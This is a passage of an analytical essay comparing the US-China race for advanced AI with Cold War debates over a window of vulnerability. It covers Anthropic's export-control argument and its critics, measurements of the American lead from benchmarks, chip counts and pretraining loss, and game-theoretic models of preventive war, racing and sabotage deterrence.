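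Nitze feared American weakness, whereas Anthropic fears that the United States will waste its strength. In that respect, its paper is closer to NSC-68, whose drafters wanted enough superiority to push back Soviet power without fighting. The consequences of a mistake also vary greatly. Washington could not undo a strike on China, but it could relax export controls that turned out to be unnecessary, although it would not recover the lost trade or goodwill.

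### The window from the Chinese side

If Anthropic's policy worked, China would be the side facing a window of vulnerability. Anthropic expects that Chinese laboratories would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. It calls the resulting American advantage "overwhelming" and thinks it would deter aggression. A Chinese planner might instead fear how the United States would use that advantage, much as Soviet officers saw the exposed American silos as a sign of aggressive intent.

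Some Chinese experts already describe a dangerous gap. After the release of Mythos Preview, one cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said they may fall further behind because they lack chips. Anthropic chose these remarks to support its case, and the executives have a reason to stress the shortage if they want to buy more chips. Still, companies on both sides of the export controls describe the same shortage, which is some evidence that compute is important.

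There is less evidence that China sees AGI as an approaching deadline. Stokes finds that Beijing is giving AGI more priority, but that it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, observed that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered. Beijing has put much of its effort into robotics and spreading AI through the economy. Anyone who assumes that Chinese leaders share Silicon Valley's view of AGI risks the same mirror-imaging that Team B accused American analysts of.

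Chinese news sites reacted angrily to the CNAS report. The article on 华侨网 describes China as favouring human control over military AI and opposing the division of technology into rival blocs. It accepts that a think tank does not make American policy, but argues that open discussion of bombing damages relations and that competition over technology does not justify war. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the mainland Chinese news site 观察者网, also objects to treating a hypothetical technology as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure.

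These journalists' views, like public Soviet statements about nuclear war, are weak evidence of what the leadership thinks. But Chinese officials could take precautions against a strike even if they thought one unlikely. They could disperse or hide their data centres, as the Soviet Union put missiles on mobile launchers. American agencies would then find it harder to tell how close China was to AGI, and might be more inclined to assume that it was close.

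### A deadline that keeps moving

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper about two weeks after it appeared, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. Amodei then expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, while the new paper uses 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him throughout that time that AGI was two years away.

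Garthoff noticed the same pattern in early Cold War estimates of the Soviet threat. But Anthropic's forecast may have moved less than Ding suggests. The company expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which allows for arrival in 2027. By May 2026, only the early end of Amodei's range had clearly become less likely.

A forecast that gets the timing wrong can still be right about the direction. Soviet missiles did become accurate enough to threaten the silos, about ten years after American intelligence said they were. One of Ding's readers objected that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of massive improvement in a short time, and had largely dismissed the idea that AI would speed up its own development. Ding had considered it, but thought organisations would still need time to adjust. The jump in bug-fixing that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview gives that objection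 some support. Ding called the model a wake-up call, but noted that many systems at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had proved relatively well protected.

Faster progress would make a short deadline more plausible, but it would not show that a lead of a year or two would be decisive. Ding disputes that second claim most. He expects AI to spread slowly through armies and economies, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

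For Ding, the value of export controls depends on when AI transforms national power. Controls may push China to build its own advanced chips and lead other countries to avoid American suppliers. If the transformation happens by 2028, those effects will come too late to matter much. If it takes ten years or more, the United States may have delayed China briefly and made it a more independent rival.

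Ding also objects that Anthropic offers only two futures, one in which democracies lead and one in which authoritarian governments shape the rules. He thinks a capable Chinese AI industry probably would not spread repression around the world, just as the internet did not spread democracy as many Americans had hoped. He also thinks it unrealistic to divide AI into separate American and Chinese systems. For example, the American AI company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

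Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical, and its four areas of competition allow mixed outcomes, such as the United States leading in models while China leads in adoption. But the two scenarios make tighter controls look like the only alternative to a bad result. Nitze's scenario similarly gave the president only two choices, retaliation or surrender.

Ding does not develop scenarios beyond Anthropic's two, but in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy that fits neither. They would make the country more resilient, develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and keep as many options open as possible whichever country leads. They do not try to win the race or slow it. Their approach is closer to Wohlstetter's concern with what survives an attack than to Nitze's concern with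 the balance.

### What the advocates stand to gain

Anthropic would benefit commercially from much of what it recommends. It competes with Chinese laboratories, so penalties for distillation would protect its models, and support for American exports would help it find customers. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The article also notes that Anthropic published its paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Ding adds that several Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic, and suspects that this has discouraged criticism from other experts who hope to work there.

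But concern about compute is older than Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the race with China, traces part of that concern to a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, contributed to that report. By this account, the original worry was misuse by anyone, and it narrowed to China only in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic's founders therefore had reasons to hold some of these beliefs before they had a product to protect.

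People who dispute these claims also have interests at stake. Chipmakers earn more if they can sell to China, and Chinese officials who call the export controls futile want Washington to drop them. Ding argued in a book that technologies like AI spread slowly, so a rapid transformation would be evidence against his thesis.

Motives were just as mixed in the 1970s. The Air Force wanted a new missile, and many members of the Committee on the Present Danger later took jobs in the Reagan administration, which had promised to close the window. Some of their critics had negotiated or defended the arms agreements the Committee was attacking. These interests help explain which dangers each group stressed, but almost everyone who knew enough to judge the threat to American missile silos had some stake in the answer.

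Unequal access to information is a more practical problem. Senators could not check Nitze's figures against the secret war plans. Anthropic likewise knows more about its unreleased models than the legislators it hopes to persuade. Unless legislators take Anthropic's word, they need outside measurements of how far ahead American models are and whether the lead is growing.

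## Measurements of the American lead in AI

Most outside measurements of the American lead come from testing models that anyone can use. A few organisations also count chips, and since November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have released some internal data on how fast their models are improving. Estimates of the lead based on tests alone range from two to ten months, partly because analysts use different tests and measure from different starting dates.

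### Turning a score into months

Analysts usually combine many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, into one index. They measure a model's lag as the time since a leading model first reached the same score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone can download and run them. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

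Kimi's lag grew during those 29 days even though the model had not become worse. The lag is the time since the leaders passed the follower's current level, so it grows by a day every day until the follower's developers release a better model. A new record does not affect it, so Kimi's lag did not change when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and raised the record to 368.

The choice of index also affects how models compare. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first went on sale, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on a different index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. But *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Astra had a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1 on the research group Epoch AI's own index.

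Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its index by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models lag further behind on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to general ability, though it comes from only eight benchmarks.

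### Hacking tests

Cybersecurity has had the most attention because a lead there has obvious military uses. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills as the closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Two government bodies measured somewhat shorter lags. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of a Claude model released four months earlier.

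These results differ less than they appear to. Epoch AI counted the lag back from October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August. Counting back from the announcement would make the lag about two months shorter, or four or five months.

A single estimate of the lag in "cyber" also combines very different skills. On a test of finding known flaws in software, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, so somebody who quoted only this test could say that China had caught up. On a test of building working attacks from such flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In a six-hour trial, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai published these figures itself, as eWeek reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

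### Why an open-weight lag is not a national lag

Open-weight models are convenient for comparing countries because the best ones are Chinese and the best closed models are American. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, has one of the shortest lags Raschka gives, 71 days. A long series of open-weight lags therefore partly reflects how American companies chose to release their models.

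China also has models that open-weight tests miss or count late. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. If 23 October is used as the release date, the lag was 52 days instead of 64. Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, and only in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary. If so, open-weight tests will increasingly overstate how far behind China is.

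Unreleased American models cause the opposite error, making the lead look smaller than it is. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If an American laboratory holds a model back for four months and a Chinese laboratory releases its model immediately, a public lag of three months is a real lag of seven. If both wait four months, the public figure is correct, but outsiders do not know how long either side waits.

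If Chinese laboratories owe part of their scores to distillation, the copying of a rival's model by training on its answers, the lag still correctly measures how good their models are. But it doesn't measure how far behind they would be if American companies stopped the copying, and a policy of locking in the lead depends on that gap. The lag also depends partly on how soon American companies release their models, because a laboratory can't copy a model it can't access.

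### Counting chips

The American lead appears much larger when measured in compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that if Washington tightened its controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic uses the two figures side by side, although the first compares the output of two companies and the second compares the compute the two countries would have.

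The Huawei figure is a forecast that compares two companies' product plans. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, which would widen the gap, and everything China gets from suppliers other than Huawei, which would narrow it. Four percent means that Nvidia makes 25 times as much as Huawei. The estimate of 11 times is for total access to compute, and it already assumes tighter controls. Both estimates can be right only if China has substantial compute besides Huawei's new chips, such as chips bought earlier or from other suppliers.

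Epoch AI has tracked where chips ended up, which is more like counting deployed missiles than forecasting missile production. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Because the count is by country, China's share excludes the American chips that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly use in Southeast Asian data centres. It may also exclude smuggled chips, which could be numerous. In one case that Anthropic mentions, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

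A ratio like this can also be converted into a lag. Since 2024, the computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both countries' supplies grew at that rate, a country with one-seventh of the American supply would be a little over two years behind the United States, and a country with one-eleventh would be about two years and seven months behind. The lag in chips is thus several times longer than the lag in released models.

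Anthropic blames that difference on loopholes and copying. Part of it may also come from measuring compute by raw processing speed, which is an imperfect guide to useful compute. Epoch AI has built a separate index for running models because chips can differ much more at that task than in raw speed.

### What a lag is worth

To see what a few months could mean in practice, one can convert them into cost. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a follower reaches a score *m* months after the leader and pays what the leader paid at the time. The leader's own cost has fallen in the meantime, so the follower pays more by a factor of

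13^(*m*/12)

| Lag | Follower's cost compared with the leader's |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 times |
| 4 months | 2.4 times |
| 7 months | 4.5 times |
| 12 months | 13 times |
| 24 months | 169 times |

Kimi's three-month lag means an American laboratory could do the same work for about half the cost. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants is four to eight times as long, but its advantage would be far more than four to eight times as large, because it multiplies with each additional month.

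A compute gap can also be converted into a time lag. If the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year, a country with one-eleventh of the compute could, in about eleven months, do as much work at that score as the other country can do today. This lag is much shorter than the one calculated from chip supply, because costs have been falling faster than the supply of chips has grown.

All this assumes that the follower pays the leader's old costs, but actual prices don't support that. Moonshot charged $2 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 for each million it produced. Willison notes that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Prices per token are an imperfect measure of costs, since a company can sell at a loss and some models use more tokens for the same task. Still, these prices don't suggest that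 Chinese customers pay double because they are three months behind.

The conversion also covers only the cost of running a model, which is part of the cost of developing one. It leaves out tasks that the follower's model cannot do at all, and those tasks may matter most in a conflict.

The size of the American lead also does not show whether the follower has already passed some important threshold. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 compared security fixes with older code and built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser before the fixes had reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human help. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Such attacks would threaten Firefox users even if American models could have built them months earlier.

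### A faster leader

If American models are improving faster than before, a lead of the same number of months represents a larger difference in ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for evidence of faster improvement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

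METR fitted a trend to Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

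METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a more ordinary cause, the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's change of pace looks similar but came about a year later, so it might be the same one-off gain.

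That is a good objection to treating the trend as proof that AI is speeding up its own development. METR partly allows for this objection, since it thinks other factors were probably important in late 2025. METR also saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. The public scores cannot settle the question, and the answer affects the length of any window, because rivals can repeat a one-off gain but would have more trouble closing a self-reinforcing lead.

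The other sign of acceleration is a faster fall in pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. A rival three months behind would trail by about 0.006 at the old rate and about 0.039 at the new one.

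In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw disputes this interpretation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. The jump would then show OpenAI catching up rather than a lasting acceleration. The data include so few models after February that they fit both explanations about equally well.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability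 scores of 127 and 149. A laboratory that trails in pretraining could therefore narrow the gap through reinforcement learning.

The open-weight lags provide a rough check on these claims. If Chinese laboratories were three months behind in October 2025 and kept improving at the old rate while the American leaders doubled their rate, the lag a year later would have been seven and a half months. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag is closer to four months. Either the Chinese laboratories sped up too, perhaps by copying faster models, or the American leaders as a group sped up by less than Anthropic did.

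### Which way the gap is moving

Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models were three months behind on average, with a gap of 7 points, so the gap appears to have widened slightly in its later figures. It appears to have narrowed in Raschka's figures, with DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. The results can differ because Epoch AI averages over time, including months without a strong new open model, while Raschka measures each model on its release day, when it is closest to the frontier. Raschka's three models are also hand-picked flagships.

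Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the longest task they can complete in about half of attempts, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. By that measure open models trail by about 4.4 months, but the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, which is one reason for caution, but a more basic one is that small errors in a doubling time produce large errors in the forecast.

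| Measure | Change | Gap | Who could see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | Average lag rose from 3 to 4 months | Widening slightly | Anyone can test released models |
| Release-day lag of three Chinese models, Raschka | 130, 95, then 64 days | Narrowing | Anyone can test released models |
| Hacking tests, AISI | Lag fell from 6–10 to 4–7 months | Narrowing | AISI, which ran its own tests |
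| Length of tasks, Mozilla | Open models doubling faster | Narrowing | Mozilla used METR's data |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, cited by Anthropic | 4 percent in 2026, 2 percent in 2027 | Widening, if both companies meet their plans | Analysts read the companies' plans |
| Pace of improvement at Anthropic, Bot Mutiny | About twice as fast | Widening, unless rivals sped up too | METR, under Anthropic's redactions |
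| OpenAI's pretraining loss, Cotra and colleagues | Falling 7.1 times as fast | Widening, unless rivals sped up too | OpenAI, which published the results |

Measures of inputs and internal progress mostly point to a growing American lead, while several tests of finished models point to a shrinking one. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union led in throw-weight and the United States led in total warheads. Throw-weight, like compute, indicated what a country could build if it used its capacity well, while warhead counts, like test scores, were closer to what it had built. Nitze chose the measure of potential, as Anthropic does, so his conclusion depended on a forecast of what Moscow would do next, and Anthropic's depends on whether China can keep getting more out of fewer chips.

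Disagreement over the American lead in AI is milder than the nuclear debate was, because nearly every AI measure puts the United States ahead and the dispute is over how far. Throw-weight and warhead counts gave different answers about which superpower was ahead. METR's survey of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also states in its title that those capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the size of the lead may become less certain as progress speeds up.

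Those with the best evidence of a lead have reason to keep it private, since detailed proof can help rivals reduce the lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also worried that publishing the company's loss figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

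After reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR's assessment and the two loss curves cover only American companies, and the American lead depends just as much on how fast Chinese laboratories are improving.

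## Game models and crisis exercises of an AI race

Even an exact measurement of the American lead would not show how the trailing country would respond. Game models can help show how far an argument about a closing window depends on assumptions about how much the winner would gain, how much damage a war would do, and what each side knows.

### A promise the rising state cannot keep

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. Its rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

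Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that shifts in power risk war when they are both large and fast. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival at each step.

He also addressed an objection that seems to fit AI well, that some prizes cannot be shared. Two countries cannot both be first to superintelligence, but they could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of war. The same commitment problem prevents this, because the loser would not accept the result.

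A two-period version shows how this works. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*, and that probability will fall by *D* before the second period. War costs it *c* in each period, and the winner keeps the prize in both. The declining state values the second period at a fraction *d* of the first. Attacking today is therefore worth

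(*p* − *c*)(1 + *d*)

If it waits, the most its rival can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival will give it only as much as it could get by fighting then, which is *p* − *D* − *c*. Waiting is worth at most

1 + *d*(*p* − *D* − *c*)

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

*d* × *D* > 1 − *p* + *c*

Suppose *p* is 0.7, *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1. If the state's chance of winning is about to fall by 0.5, the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.4, so the state attacks. Attacking is worth 1.14, compared with 1.09 for waiting. If *c* is 0.5 instead, the right side is 0.8. The left side cannot exceed 0.63, even if the state's chance of winning is about to fall to zero, so the state does not attack however large the decline.

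The inequality assumes that *p* − *D* − *c* is not below zero. If it is, the rising state takes everything, and the declining state gets zero in the second period. The model also assumes that both sides know all the numbers and that the rising state makes the final offer. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Version of the model | Smallest fall in the chance of winning that leads to an attack |
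|---|---|
| Starting case: *p* = 0.7, *d* = 0.9, *c* = 0.1 | 0.44 |
| The declining state makes the final offer | 0.64 |
| The declining state has only an even chance today | None is large enough |
| War costs 0.2 in each period | None is large enough |
| Powell's endless game between very patient states, with war destroying a tenth of the prize | 0.11 |

The last row differs so much from the first because the games last for different lengths of time. In the two-period game, a rival that hands over the whole prize today has given up about half of what is at stake. In Powell's endless game, one period's prize is almost nothing compared with everything that follows. The two-period game is closer to an AI lead that a rival expects to erase within a few years, and Powell's is closer to a lead that would last indefinitely. The dispute over first-mover advantage therefore affects how easily a country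 could be driven to attack, as well as how much it would gain by winning the race.

War can still be too destructive to be worth starting in the endless game. If it destroys half the prize, the chance of winning would have to fall by more than 100 percentage points to justify an attack, which is impossible. This is why assured retaliation can close a window. In the 1980s the Soviet Union could expect new American missiles to threaten its silos, so its position was getting worse. But American submarines would have answered a Soviet attack with enormous destruction, whatever happened to the silos on either side.

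### Could AI make retaliation irrelevant?

Fearon applied similar reasoning to AI in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. In a disarming strike, thousands of steps would have to work the first time without a realistic test, and the other side could keep adding decoys and new ways to deliver its weapons.

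Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that loses the AI race would lose less security than advocates of racing assume, and attacking its rival would still be ruinous. He thinks each side's fear of being struck first in a crisis poses more danger than a planned attack.

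*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite assumption. It first models a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is justified only if the prize is worth more than a threshold. Ignoring the cost of the strike itself, the threshold is the damage from retaliation multiplied by the chance that the strike fails and divided by the chance that it succeeds. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success and retaliation would do damage of 900, the prize must be worth more than 100.

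In the paper's AGI race, the expected damage from a disaster does not affect the decision to deploy. The paper assumes that the winner will dominate completely, so the loser cannot retaliate, and that waiting does not reduce the risk of disaster. The second assumption is reasonable only if the rival would go ahead anyway. If one side's restraint made the other more likely to wait, the expected damage would affect the decision to deploy.

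Fear for national survival can also lead a state to attack despite the threat of retaliation. In the two-period example, a state that waits can at worst end up with nothing. Suppose instead that being at the rival's mercy is twice as bad as holding the whole prize is good, and that losing a war also leaves a state at its rival's mercy. Suppose too that the rival will be unbeatable by the second period. With a war cost of 0.5, attacking is then worth −0.76 and waiting is worth −0.80, so the declining state attacks.

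Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure a rival with this fear. They see two main difficulties. First, a penalty for breaking a promise may look heavy today but become trivial to a country once AI has made it vastly more powerful. Second, even if the rival believes today's leaders, their successors might have different goals, or the leaders themselves might change once domination became possible. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make it hard or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival, including limits built into AI hardware.

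They are more hopeful that a rival will hold back if it is unsure. It may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. Suppose that, in the starting case of the two-period model, AI would reduce the declining state's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.1. The state would attack only if it thought this drop was more than 74 percent likely. If it was 90 percent sure of each of the three points and treated them as independent, it would put the likelihood at only 73 percent, so it would not attack. But the threshold is much lower in Powell's endless game, so doubt provides less protection if the rival expects the American advantage to be permanent.

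### Racing or holding back

Most models of the AI race leave out war and ask whether each country should speed up. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers war, starting from the assumptions of those who favor racing. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival with the same beliefs would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it.

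They find three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence means. But then they are not racing, and the United States has little reason to.
- It keeps the project secret, which is unlikely given the energy, chips and people involved.
- Its rivals think they might win. But then the race is close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

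The argument works well against the claim that a country must win because the winner will take everything, but less well against the case for seeking a moderate lead. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improves gradually, other countries can probably keep up, and no one gains a decisive advantage.

They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their table, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one country gets 2 and the other gets 0. Read in the usual order, the table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the other country did. Their explanation fits only if the country that races gets the 2.

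With that correction, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because the model assigns mutual restraint a payoff of 10. If that payoff were only 3, the country would need to see more than a 50 percent chance.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a more general condition at RAND. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one will develop AGI first, which is worth *A*, while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* that represents the added risk of catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's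 dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, so that the gain is 1.6. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Choices | If the shared cost is 1 | If the shared cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 |
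| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3.4 | 2.4 |

If the danger from acceleration lowers each country's payoff by 1, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 instead of 6. If it lowers each payoff by 2, neither wants to accelerate first, but each still wants to follow if the other does. Mutual acceleration remains stable however large the loss, because in the model the full loss applies as soon as one country accelerates, and the second adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the ones that later work could change. If the second country's acceleration added enough danger to lower its own payoff by more than a further 1.6, it would do better to hold back even against a rival that was racing.

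They also model a race that lasts many rounds, with AGI possible in each. In such a race, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off and countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly. The second condition may be hard to meet, since a company that moves faster often has a better product to sell. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) extends this work by calculating how much a country must stand to lose from racing before a moratorium on superintelligence serves its own interests.

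*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage to the game. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root finds that "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

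Repeating the game can support restraint in one of the two RAND papers but makes rivalry worse in the other. Both find that shared danger makes cooperation attractive, but neither can show that governments see enough of that danger to cooperate. A government that thinks AGI will be safe and very valuable will take the same models as a reason to race.

### Whether threats of sabotage can keep the peace

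In Root's one-round game, countries carry out sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope instead that the threat of sabotage will be enough to stop anyone from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that this deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. The paper notes that governments could improve both abilities.

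In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum generally favour deterrence over racing, but warn that better security may make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. That would leave only missile attacks, a situation they call dangerously unstable. Even before that point, a country that can sabotage its rival this year but expects the rival's data centres to be well protected next year has a closing window of its own and a reason to act early.

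Sabotage also changes what an attacker stands to lose in the commitment problem. Retaliation protects a country by threatening an attacker with heavy losses, but a cyberattack may take few resources and be hard to trace. In an essay in the same collection as Fearon's, Karl Mueller notes that defences discourage an attack only if the attacker loses something by attempting it. If the attacker would lose almost nothing, even a small chance of success may be worth taking. However, successful sabotage may only delay a project, whereas the winner of the war in the two-period model keeps the prize.

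Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival. A country must pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for what it left exposed. Threats work poorly if nobody can tell who was responsible for an attack. Protection also conflicts with the proposal by Hendrycks and his colleagues, because security that stops a reckless attack also stops the sabotage meant to deter a bid for dominance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr would rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience, which would reduce what a country stood to lose if its rival got ahead.

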